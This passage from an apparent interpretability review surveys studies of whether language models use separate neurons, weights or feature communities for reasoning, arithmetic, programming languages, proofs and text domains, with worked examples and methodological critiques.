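This comparison doesn't establish that the ability to reason causes the division, because GPT-2 also differs from the other six models in size, training text and instruction tuning. It has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is 37 neurons per task, and the overlap between such small sets is noisy. Attribution patching also gives little signal when a model's output barely differs between two prompts. A cleaner test would ask one of the large models trivial questions about the same texts, such as which of two words came last. If the domains still used separate neurons, vocabulary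 would be the likely reason.

A second control measured prompt similarity between tasks using word counts and three kinds of embeddings. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity gave adjusted Rand indices between 0.04 and 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neuron overlap. In a regression that controlled for prompt similarity, tasks from the same domain still had higher neuron overlap, although the effect was smallest with sentence embeddings, the richest of the four measures. Prompt wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

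Both controls exclude the answers. In nine of the 20 formal tasks, most answers are numerals, and attribution patching measures neurons at the last token before the answer. A neuron that raises the probability of certain digits could therefore rank highly in all nine tasks, even if the model worked out each answer differently. Prompt layout could also increase overlap. Seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones show two worked examples before the question, which might partly explain why physical reasoning overlaps most with other domains.

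Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, separated the format of an answer from the calculation behind it. They studied circuits, small parts of a model that can do a task almost on their own, in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted connections between larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks), not neurons. They compared calculating "2 * 1 + 3" with calculating "two times one plus three", with both question and answer in words. They also asked the models to spell out the same expression without calculating it.

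The two calculations used similar circuits despite having no vocabulary in common, whereas spelling out an expression used a different circuit from calculating it. Circuits for arithmetic also differed from those for grammar. These results are evidence against the idea that arithmetic tasks share circuits only because they share numerals. They do not cover code, which was not among the tasks, and two tasks that use the same feed-forward block could still rely on different neurons inside it.

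### Earlier searches for reasoning modules

The idea that language and reasoning might separate in language models came partly from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues. They distinguished formal linguistic competence, knowing the rules and words of a language, from functional competence, using language to reason or to understand a situation. They suggested that models would need to be modular to master both. Arithmetic and logic count as functional in this scheme, although they are classed as "formal reasoning" in the 46 tasks.

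In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They found circuits for five tasks on grammar and word meaning and five on reasoning, situations and facts. Their method also multiplies activation differences by gradients, but it averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which makes the approximation more accurate.

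The circuits barely reflected the division between language tasks and reasoning or knowledge tasks. The median overlap was 15% for pairs of language tasks, 11% for pairs of reasoning or knowledge tasks, and 11% for mixed pairs. In a further test on Llama-3 8B, the circuit for simple arithmetic didn't overlap especially strongly with the circuit for identifying years later than a given one, although both tasks involve numbers. Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call an MLP backbone. Excluding these blocks lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%.

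A different measure did show a division between reasoning and language tasks. Suppose a model scores "are" 4 points above "is" after "the keys" and 4 points below it after "the key". If the researchers keep only one circuit's connections intact and give every other connection its values from the second prompt, "are" might score 2.8 points above "is". The circuit has then recovered 6.8 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 85%, the level Hanna and colleagues required for a task's own circuit. Using one task's circuit for another task recovered little even within a group, with a median of 11% between language tasks and 14% between reasoning tasks, but it recovered only 1% to 5% across the two groups.

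AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a simpler method from neuroscience called a localiser. They compared activations on sentences with activations on strings of non-words and selected the 1% of units (hidden-state coordinates, not MLP neurons) that differed most reliably. Setting these units to zero severely damaged language performance in all ten models, while zeroing random units had little effect.

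To find units for reasoning, the researchers compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, then tested the selected units on mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If the units supported demanding reasoning, the models should have lost more accuracy on the harder questions, but only three of ten did. Using the same approach, they found units for social reasoning in four of ten models.

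Hanna and colleagues object even to the positive result for language. They argue that a search for differences in activation is likely to pick coordinates with values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. As with massive activations, zeroing these coordinates could cause a general breakdown that looks like a loss of language. The results for language units and language neurons fit this objection. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model without its language units could no longer do any task posed in words, whereas replacing the language neurons in the 46-task study lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point.

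### Why subjects showed no comparable modules

When Armstrong and colleagues sorted questions by academic subject, they found no neurons active mainly for one subject, and masking a subject's neurons had only moderately selective effects. The two studies differ in many ways, several of which could explain the contrast, so their results don't contradict each other.

Model size could matter, because Armstrong and colleagues used models with up to 7 billion parameters and modules might form in larger ones. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the hard-versus-easy arithmetic localiser to models with up to 90 billion parameters, including four of the six in the 46-task study. Zeroing the selected 1% of units damaged mathematics no more than zeroing random units, and zeroing the least active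 units did more damage than either. Zeroing the arithmetic units also harmed social reasoning more than zeroing the units chosen for social reasoning.

A search can thus fail to find modules even in a large model. Large models don't seem to be necessary either, since Kisako and colleagues separated arithmetic from grammar in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Among the six larger models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains also shows no trend with size. It was 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion-parameter models and 4.3 at 123 billion.

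The method of choosing neurons is therefore a more likely explanation, since attribution can find neurons that a search by activity would miss. But localisers and attribution are hard to compare directly, because the localiser studies used hidden-state coordinates and contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. That contrast would cancel out neurons that both kinds of problem need, just as a minimal pair cancels out the plus-sign neuron.

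The measured separation also depends on how many neurons are changed. Armstrong and colleagues masked 2% of each model's neurons, compared with 0.1% in the main analysis of the 46 tasks. When Han and colleagues replaced 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within domains was 9 times the loss across them, but the ratio fell to 4.7 at 1% and 2.6 at 5%. For academic subjects, the ratio was roughly between 2 and 4. The studies measured damage differently, so these ratios are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that the gap between academic subjects and reasoning tasks might be smaller if both studies had changed the same share of neurons.

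The most interesting explanation is that models divide their neurons by computation rather than by topic. The items within each of the 46 tasks all require the same operation, while an exam subject mixes recall, calculation and reading comprehension. The same computation can also recur in several subjects, so its neurons would seem unselective in a comparison between subjects. Masking code-selective neurons also harmed performance on school mathematics, which fits this explanation if code and school mathematics rely on the same formal operations.

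Han and colleagues suggest that computations might separate to avoid interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel can require deduction, an understanding of motives and a sense of whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all three, the signals would interfere, and learning one skill could damage another. By this reasoning, skills that a text often needs together should separate most, while skills that rarely occur together could share neurons with little interference, as superposition would predict. Comparing the neuron overlap between tasks with how often their skills appear together in training text could test this, but the 46-task study didn't include that comparison.

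None of these studies compared topics and computations with the same method in the same model, either. One could do so by making minimal pairs from two kinds of physics, chemistry and economics problems: those that require a single multiplication and those that require recalling a definition. If the top neurons grouped by operation, the computational explanation would be right. If they grouped by subject, the earlier experiments more likely failed to find subject modules because of how they selected neurons.

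## Neurons for mathematics, programming languages and proofs

A model's neurons for code might respond to how code is written or to what a program does. The same ambiguity arises in mathematics, where "7 + 5" and "seven plus five" are one calculation in two notations. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by changing the notation but not the computation, for example by asking a model to solve the same problem in Go and in Java. Neurons that matter in only one version respond to the notation, while those that matter in both may respond to the computation or to something else the versions share.

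### Pruning away the ability to code

An early attempt to remove coding ability from a language model came from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. They wanted a way to delete dangerous skills and chose coding as a harmless test case. They gave each MLP neuron the score

score = M_code / (M_other + ε),

where M is the neuron's average absolute activation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The other text was the Pile without most of its GitHub code. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no neurons were left, measuring performance at every step. Apart from ε, this ranks neurons exactly as the domain share of Armstrong and colleagues would with two domains, because a ratio of r corresponds to a share of r/(1 + r).

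In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on other text by about 20%. Perplexity on other text had doubled by the time perplexity on code had risen 64-fold.

We can infer little about mathematics from this large difference, because the figure for other text averages over everything in the Pile. The 64-fold rise for code is six doublings. If mathematics made up a tenth of the other text and were affected as much as code, it would contribute 0.6 of the one doubling measured there. The deleted neurons could therefore have been as necessary for mathematics as for code.

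Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from general text, which suggests that programming languages share many neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots did not determine whether they had removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code. Comparing several programming languages can help distinguish the two.

### Neurons for a single programming language

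In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) looked for neurons specific to C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They first tried LAPE, the entropy measure that other researchers had used for human languages, but it worked badly. For example, removing the Llama neurons that LAPE assigned to JavaScript raised the model's JavaScript score from 40.9% to 47.1%.

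Their own measure, the programming language specialisation (PLS) score, also takes into account how much a neuron affects the model's predictions:

PLS(n, L) = average over code samples in language L of |activation of n| × |gradient of the loss|.

As in attribution patching, multiplying by the gradient gives a low score to a neuron that is very active but hardly affects the predictions. A neuron counts as specific to Go only if its score on Go is at least 1.5 times its score on any other language. Yin and colleagues then kept the top 1% by score. Unlike attribution patching with minimal pairs, this method doesn't cancel out what all samples of a language have in common, so it can find neurons for a keyword that appears in every program.

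They tested the neurons on HumanEval-X, which poses the same 164 problems in each language. The model had three attempts at each problem and succeeded if any of its programs passed all the tests. These are the success rates, in percent, on the language whose neurons they removed:

| Language | Llama, intact | Llama, own neurons removed | Llama, random removal | Qwen, intact | Qwen, own neurons removed | Qwen, random removal |
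|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |
| Java | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 | 76.8 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| Python | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 76.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| Go | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 71.3 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 | 98.2 | 79.9 | 94.5 |

Go gives the clearest result. Removing 315 neurons from the Llama model cut the number of problems it solved in Go from 57 to 7, but didn't change the number it solved in Java. The problems were the same in both languages, so the model could evidently still work out the algorithms, and the removed neurons are tied to Go's notation.

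These neurons may also have a narrow function. A program with one invalid line fails every test, so a model that could no longer follow a single rule of Go would score as badly as one that could no longer write Go at all. Measuring the loss on each token of correct Go programs would show how much of the model's ability in Go is damaged.

The Python neurons in the Llama model are less specific. Removing them lowered the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, a larger drop than removing JavaScript's own neurons caused. In the Qwen model, removing the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript. Removing the C++ neurons reduced Java performance in both models, perhaps because the two languages have similar syntax.

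The random removals were surprisingly damaging. Removing a random 0.17% of neurons lowered the Llama model's C++ score by 16 points, whereas Zhou and colleagues removed a random 10% from their models and no task's score fell by more than 16 points. The definition of a neuron may explain the difference. The percentages in the paper imply a total of over 1.3 million neurons, about three times the number of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and Yin and colleagues also removed units in the attention step. Some of these units probably write directly into the hidden state, and each of those combines many contributions.

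Because the damage is this large, it has to be compared with the damage from removing random neurons. For Python in the Qwen model, removing the Python neurons and removing random ones gave scores 11 points apart, with a standard error of about 5.5, which is borderline evidence of a real difference. Stronger evidence of selectivity is that the model scored higher on all four other languages without the Python neurons than without random ones.

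In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English, and used perplexity to test the results. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found neurons specific mainly to one language for most of the languages, but could hardly do so for Java and C#. In CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further, mainly on code, only the English neurons stood out clearly. They suggest that this training led the programming languages to share neurons, though the two models also differ in other ways.

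The two studies reached opposite conclusions about LAPE in nearly the same setting, possibly because they used different tests. Removing neurons can slightly raise perplexity on Java without changing which Java programs pass.

In both models, most of the neurons exclusive to one programming language were in the last three layers, where the model is about to produce a token, which is consistent with these neurons handling notation.

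### What programming languages share

Yin and colleagues also identified 12,087 neurons in the Llama model and 27,086 in the Qwen model that scored highly for all five languages. Removing them reduced every score to zero. They conclude that these neurons encode universal programming constructs.

Removing 12,087 random neurons from the Llama model was enough to lower its scores to between 8% and 21%, so much of the collapse comes from the number of neurons removed. The test also covered only programming and not ordinary prose, so we can't tell whether the neurons that every programming language needs are specific to code. They may be necessary for English too, like the 90 neurons whose removal disabled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on everything from mathematics to general knowledge.

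In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues averaged each layer's hidden states over a program's tokens and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of programs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Some pairs were a program and a copy with renamed variables, and others were solutions to the same problem in two languages. Similarity was high and stable in layers 8 to 15 of the 32-layer Llama model and layers 31 to 43 of the 64-layer Qwen model. A linear probe for each token's grammatical role, such as part of a loop, was least accurate at layer 9 of the Llama model and layer 36 of the Qwen model. Yin and colleagues call these middle regions "concept layers", where the model represents what a program does largely independently of its language.

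Massive activations on the first token can also produce high cosine similarity. If they add the same vector of length 3 to every program's average, and the remaining parts have length 1 and are orthogonal to that vector and to each other, any two programs will have a similarity of 9/10. The proper baseline is therefore the similarity between programs that solve different problems. Yin and colleagues report that averages from the concept layers could identify programs with the same function without further training, which is indirect evidence that such programs are more similar to each other than to programs with different functions.

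Kargaran and colleagues took 581 code snippets, each written in seven languages, and counted how often a snippet was more similar to its translation than to any non-matching snippet. Just before the last layer, this happened about 90% of the time on average. However, the translations kept the same variable names and usually the same comments, so the similarity could have come from these shared words. Renaming the variables and deleting the comments would remove them.

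They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to see which tokens that layer favours. When CodeLlama translated a loop from Java into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots, the middle layers favoured words from English or other programming languages, such as "range" and "until". This suggests that the model represents the idea of a range before it produces the Rust syntax, but the logit lens only decodes the layers, so it doesn't show that the model needs this intermediate step.

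### Weights for word problems

Most searches for "mathematics neurons" use GSM8K, whose questions combine reading a story, planning a solution and doing arithmetic. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for individual weights instead of neurons. The weight that connects input j to output i receives the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × Aⱼ,

where Aⱼ measures how active input j is on a set of texts. They calculated the scores once on mathematics and once on other text, either reading comprehension questions from RACE or general knowledge questions from MMLU. In each layer, they took the highest-scoring weights for mathematics and discarded those that were also among the highest for the other text.

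A weight has the same size whatever the text, so only the activity of its input can make it specific to mathematics. Suppose a weight needs a score above 1 to be included in either list, and its input has an activity of 4 on mathematics and 2 on other text. Weights between 0.25 and 0.5 are then only in the mathematics list. A weight of 0.8 has a higher score on mathematics than these weights, but the method discards it because it is in both lists. The method therefore keeps the part of the network that is used more for mathematics than for other text, and leaves out some of what mathematics needs.

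Setting these weights to zero destroyed GSM8K performance in all five models tested, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Performance on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as it did after deleting the same number of random weights. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the deleted weights made up 1.5% to 1.8% of the model. Performance also fell on other mathematics tests but was mostly preserved on five tests of language and everyday reasoning.

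GSM8K requires a written solution of several steps, whereas RACE and MMLU only require choosing an option, so a model that could no longer write long answers might show the same pattern. But the damage also lowered performance on MathQA, a multiple-choice test, and in the examples that Christ and colleagues give, the damaged model still answered other questions coherently. They didn't test programming, which also requires long, structured answers and would have shown whether code depends on the same weights. Their result therefore separates mathematics from reading and general knowledge, but not from code.

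Christ and colleagues also found the selected weights spread evenly over the layers and inferred that mathematical reasoning is distributed throughout the model. But they chose the same share of top weights in every layer, so a fairly even spread was likely anyway. In contrast, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), which describes experiments that removed whole layers, reports that a few layers in Qwen and Llama models are critical for GSM8K and for MATH500, a set of competition problems. The same layers remained critical after further training.

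Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 or 1.01, instead of deleting them, raised GSM8K scores by 4% to 17%. These gains are less certain than the losses from deletion, because Christ and colleagues tried eight proportions of top weights and reported the best one, using 200 test questions.

*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) repeated both interventions in English, German, French and Hindi. The best English result for the same 1-billion-parameter model was a relative gain of 9.7%, or six to seven more correct answers out of 200. This was the best of 20 settings, so some of the gain is probably luck. In larger models, English scores changed by between −1.4% and 2.4%.

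Shomali and colleagues read the answers that scaling had corrected and found that most of the corrections were to arithmetic, while the reasoning was largely unchanged. This suggests that the weights are more involved in calculating than in planning a solution.

Removing about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B substantially raised its English GSM8K score under strict marking, which requires the answer in a set format, but hardly changed it under flexible marking, which accepts any suitable number in the text. The model had mainly become better at following the format of the worked examples. Before any deletion, it scored 73.5% under strict marking and 81.5% under flexible marking, so a change in formatting alone could move the strict score by about 8 points.

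The weights selected in different languages partly overlapped, most of all in the middle layers. This overlap could come from weights involved in the computation, which stays the same when a problem is translated, or from neurons that respond to the numerals and equations, which translation also preserves. The word-problem studies do not show which explanation is correct.

### The same arithmetic in three notations

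In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same sums as symbols, short word problems and Python code. For each notation, they used attribution patching to shortlist MLP neurons, then tested each one by activation patching. They looked only at the last token before the answer and, in the 8-billion-parameter model, only at the second half of the layers.

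The three lists overlapped most when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Replacing the activations of the shared neurons with their averages severely weakened the correct answer in all three notations, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, the model performed almost as well as before when only the shared neurons in those layers were left intact, as long as the lists were long enough.

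A model's accuracy at multiplication can depend on the notation. The 8-billion-parameter model got 96.9% of the multiplications right in Python, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model had solved in Python but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing. Copying activations from word problems worked about as well as copying them from Python.

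This is good evidence that the later layers read the answer from the same neurons in every notation, but weaker evidence that those neurons do the calculation, because the copied activations may already contain the answer. Many of the shared neurons respond to properties of the result, such as its digits. As with the 46 tasks, some of the sharing could also come from neurons that help produce numerals, although the results of Kisako and colleagues make this less likely.

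Questions about cyclic quantities, such as hours, provide more persuasive evidence because they hardly look like addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that are important for adding numbers. The cyclic questions depend on some of the same neurons, and only one neuron important for hours falls outside the 28. With every other MLP neuron in that layer set to zero, the model still got 86% of additions right, compared with 95% when intact. The cutoff that gave 28 neurons was chosen by eye, but the overlap suggests that these neurons respond to the computation rather than the form of the question.

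By contrast, the labels in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) can't separate the two. The paper used a language model to judge whether the ten tokens that each neuron promotes most are mathematical. A neuron that promotes an equals sign would pass this test whether it helps to solve equations or only to write them.

If a sum inside a Python program uses the same neurons as a sum in a school exercise, mathematics and code can't be completely separate in these models. But the shared part may be small, because single operations on small whole numbers are a tiny part of either domain. None of these experiments tested whether the arithmetic neurons also matter for ordinary prose.

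### Proofs

The June 2025 conjecture included mathematical proofs, but neither arithmetic nor GSM8K contains any. The answer to a word problem is a number, whereas a proof has to justify each step from what came before, so a model could do one well and the other badly.

A single search of preprints found no study of individual neurons, though such work may exist. The search covered the internal representations of theorem-proving models, the probing of their hidden states and the interpretability of formal proofs. The closest results are about what models can do with proofs in two forms.

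One form is ordinary mathematical prose. The other is a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Here is a very short Lean proof, adapted from an example in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026):

`theorem swap (x y : Nat) (h : x = y) : y = x := by exact h.symm`

It takes two natural numbers, x and y, and an assumption, h, that x equals y. The claim is that y equals x, and the end of the line proves it by reversing h. In prose, the proof would be "Since x equals y, y equals x."

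Lean is also a programming language, as *ProofBridge* (2025) explains, so a Lean proof is both mathematics and code. If removing a set of neurons damaged both Lean proofs and Python programs, those neurons might process notation that the two share. If it damaged Lean proofs and prose proofs but not programs, the neurons would more likely be used for the reasoning in proofs.

Performance results hint that the two forms of proof are connected. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write an informal thought before each step of a Lean proof. The share of theorems it could prove within 64 attempts rose from 43.4% to 46.3%. Informal reasoning can evidently help with formal proofs, but this doesn't show that the same neurons handle both, and the extra text also gives the model more room to compute. *ProofBridge* represents prose proofs and Lean proofs in a common vector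 space, but it was designed to match the two forms, so it can't show that an ordinary language model does the same.

The example above suggests how to run the missing experiment. Changing the assumption from "x = y" to "y = x" makes the reversal unnecessary, so the Lean proof ends in "h" instead of "h.symm", and the prose version changes from "by symmetry" to "by assumption". Researchers could use attribution patching on many such pairs to find the neurons that determine whether the model reverses the equation, separately for Lean and for prose. They could then remove the neurons found in Lean and test the model on prose proofs and on Lean programs that contain no proofs. Harming only the prose proofs would suggest that the neurons handle a step of reasoning, while harming only the Lean programs would suggest that they handle the notation.

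## Groups of units found in co-activation graphs

Researchers looked for code neurons and arithmetic neurons using texts they had already sorted by domain or task, so they could find only the divisions they had thought to look for. They could instead run a model on a mixed collection of texts, group its units by which ones are active together, and only then check which texts activate each group. If mathematics and code have separate subnetworks, the units of each should end up in different groups. Finding different groups wouldn't prove that the subnetworks are separate, though, because units can be active together on code even if the model doesn't need them to write it.

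### Communities and modularity

A community in a graph is a set of nodes with more edges among themselves than their degrees would lead one to expect. The standard score for a division into communities is modularity:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (D/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the communities. L is the number of edges inside a community, D is the total degree of its nodes, and m is the number of edges in the whole graph. The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside the community if someone rewired the graph at random while keeping every node's degree.

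In an example graph of six units, units 1, 2 and 3 are active together on code, and units 4, 5 and 6 are active together on proofs. Each trio forms a triangle of three edges. Units 3 and 4 both respond to brackets, so a seventh edge joins them.

| Communities | Share of edges inside | Expected share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
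| {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| All six together | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The division by domain has the highest Q. Real graphs have too many possible divisions to try them all, so researchers use shortcuts such as the Louvain method. It starts with every node in its own community and moves nodes one at a time to whichever neighbouring community raises Q the most. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. For correlation graphs, Q is calculated from sums of edge weights instead of counts of edges.

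The method places every node in exactly one community, so a bracket unit used in both mathematics and code is still assigned to a single community. It also finds communities in almost any graph, including random ones, so a positive Q needs to be compared with a suitable null model.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

If superposition is common, single neurons make poor nodes, because one neuron may help represent features from several domains. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

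x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d are the same for every token, while the strengths f vary, and most of them are zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty λ for each feature in use. With λ = 0.1, two features that leave an error of 0.3 give a loss of 0.5, while five features that leave an error of 0.05 give a loss of 0.55, so training favours using two features. In the earlier toy network, which stored three features in two neurons, an ideal autoencoder would recover all three directions.

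In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped such features in Gemma-2-2b, an open model from Google. Their autoencoder for the hidden state at layer 12 has about 16,000 features, of which about 41 are active on a typical token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, cut each into at most four blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features were active at least once in each block.

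Their preferred measure of affinity between two features is the phi coefficient. Write m₁₁ for the number of blocks with both features, m₀₀ for those with neither, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ for those with only one. Then

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √( (m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀) ).

The φ coefficient is the Pearson correlation of two yes-or-no variables, so it is closely related to the edges in graph probing. If two rare features each occur in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 60 of them, their φ is 0.56. Two common features that each occur in 900 blocks and share 810 have a φ of 0, because independent features would share that many on average. Jaccard overlap ranks the pairs in the opposite order, with 0.43 for the rare pair and 0.82 for the common pair.

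Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, which divides the nodes into a chosen number of groups with strong affinities within each group. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers, while code and mathematics stayed together. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five affinity measures they tried.

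A division by domain can emerge without domain labels, but this one didn't separate mathematics from code. It sorted 16,000 features into only two or three groups, and a finer division might have separated mathematics and code. The Pile's dedicated mathematics subset also consists of short, machine-generated exercises. Mathematical prose like that in research papers may have activated the scientific group instead.

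Li and colleagues also tested whether features that are active in the same blocks point in similar directions. They grouped the features a second time by direction and measured how much the two groupings overlapped. They then trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. The two results exceeded those from shuffled labels and random directions by 954 and 74 standard deviations, respectively.

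These figures show that the match exists, but it may not be strong, because with thousands of features even a modest match can be many standard deviations from chance. Some match is also expected, since features with similar directions tend to respond to similar hidden states. Neither test measured how cleanly the groups separate domains, and Li and colleagues didn't ablate any group.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a later paper, gives a reason to doubt using single features as nodes. It finds that when a model represents something as a curve or surface, the autoencoder covers it with many small, partly redundant features. For example, a model might track the depth of nested brackets along a curve, and the autoencoder might have separate features for depths one, two and three. The paper recommends analysing groups of features as units, which supports clustering.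 But its finding also means that the number of nodes a domain gets depends partly on how the autoencoder happened to divide it.

### Communities without domains in Gemma 3

Deng and Jin found communities of a quite different kind in a similar graph. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* covers the 270-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The graph's nodes come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use a few active features to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Each layer has 16,384 features, and the edges reflect co-activation over one million tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

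Both models reproduced four properties of networks in the cerebral cortex, at similar numerical values:

- Small-world topology: nodes have tightly linked neighbourhoods, yet a short path connects most pairs.
- Modular communities.
- Scale-free hubs: a few nodes have very many edges.
- A dissociation between structural and functional connections.

Deng and Jin found that the hubs and larger communities followed a hierarchy of tokenisation, syntax, semantics and morphology. These levels of language processing apply to text on any subject. Deng and Jin don't match communities to domains such as mathematics or code.

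The choice of text could explain the difference from Gemma-2-2b. Educational web pages probably contain little code, and features that are rarely active can't form a clear community. In a million tokens, two features that are each active on one token in 1,000 would be active together about once by chance, so one extra coincidence would double the apparent link between them. Li and colleagues used up to 51 million tokens.

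Another possible explanation is the length of text over which features count as active together. A feature for the Python keyword "def" and one for indentation are rarely active on the same token, but nearly every block of Python contains both. Measuring co-activation over blocks of 256 tokens therefore tends to group features by subject or text type, while measuring it token by token tends to group them by grammatical role. If Deng and Jin compared single tokens, one would expect communities for syntax even in a model that also has groups for domains.

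The resemblance to the cortex is weak evidence about how the model divides its work. Correlation graphs tend to contain tightly connected groups because two units that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. If unit A correlates with B at 0.9 and B with C at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or higher. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) argues that network measures are informative about transformers only if researchers specify which graph they measure and which null model they compare it with.

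### Overlapping networks in news, mathematics and code

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows a unit to belong to several groups. It treats each unit's activity as a weighted sum of hidden signals and looks for signals that are as statistically independent as possible. If one signal rises at line breaks and another at numerals, a unit that responds to both has a large weight on each. Units with large weights on the same signal form a functional network, a term neuroscientists use for groups found this way in brain scans.

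Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*. Their units are the numbers that each feed-forward block adds to the hidden state. GPT-2 has 768 units in each of its 12 layers, for a total of 9,216. Each unit combines contributions from all the MLP neurons in its block.

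From 100 texts of each type, they extracted ten template networks. They then ran ICA on further individual texts and counted the networks whose Jaccard overlap with a template exceeded 0.2. This is a loose criterion, since two networks of 30 units reach 0.2 when they share only ten. These are the counts for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Template | Code | Mathematics | Encyclopedia | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
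| 8 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 58 | 55 | 73 | 64 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | 70 | 64 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The other four templates had at most three matches in any type of text. Two networks occur almost only in code, one occurs in all types of text, one occurs in every type except code, and none is specific to mathematics.

This reading requires the ten templates to be the same for all four types of text, and the paper doesn't make clear whether Liu and colleagues computed a separate set for each. Judging by the counts, they probably used one set, because templates 7 and 10 dominate in news, encyclopedia text and mathematics. ICA returns its components in no meaningful order, so the same two template numbers would be unlikely to dominate in all three if the sets were separate.

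Mathematics is therefore grouped with prose in Qwen2.5-3B, whereas it was grouped with code in Gemma-2-2b. The mathematics texts for Qwen2.5-3B came from MathQA, whose word problems are mostly ordinary English sentences, while the Pile exercises used for Gemma-2-2b contain more bare notation. This probably explains the difference. If so, both groupings reflect how mathematics is written, and neither shows whether the models use the same units for calculation as for code.

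The pattern also varied between models. In GPT-2, most templates matched networks from all four types of text. In ChatGLM3-6B, hardly any networks matched, and no template had more than eight matches for any type. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions among more networks than ten components can capture, but ChatGLM3-6B's networks might equally well be less stable.

Fixing the units in GPT-2's ten functional networks at zero, less than 2% of the model's units, lowered its accuracy at sorting news articles from 86% to 56%. Masking a random 15% of units left accuracy at 85%. The individual networks differed widely in importance. Removing one with 36 units lowered accuracy to 57%, while removing another with 37 units left it at 85%, so belonging to a functional network doesn't guarantee that a unit is important.

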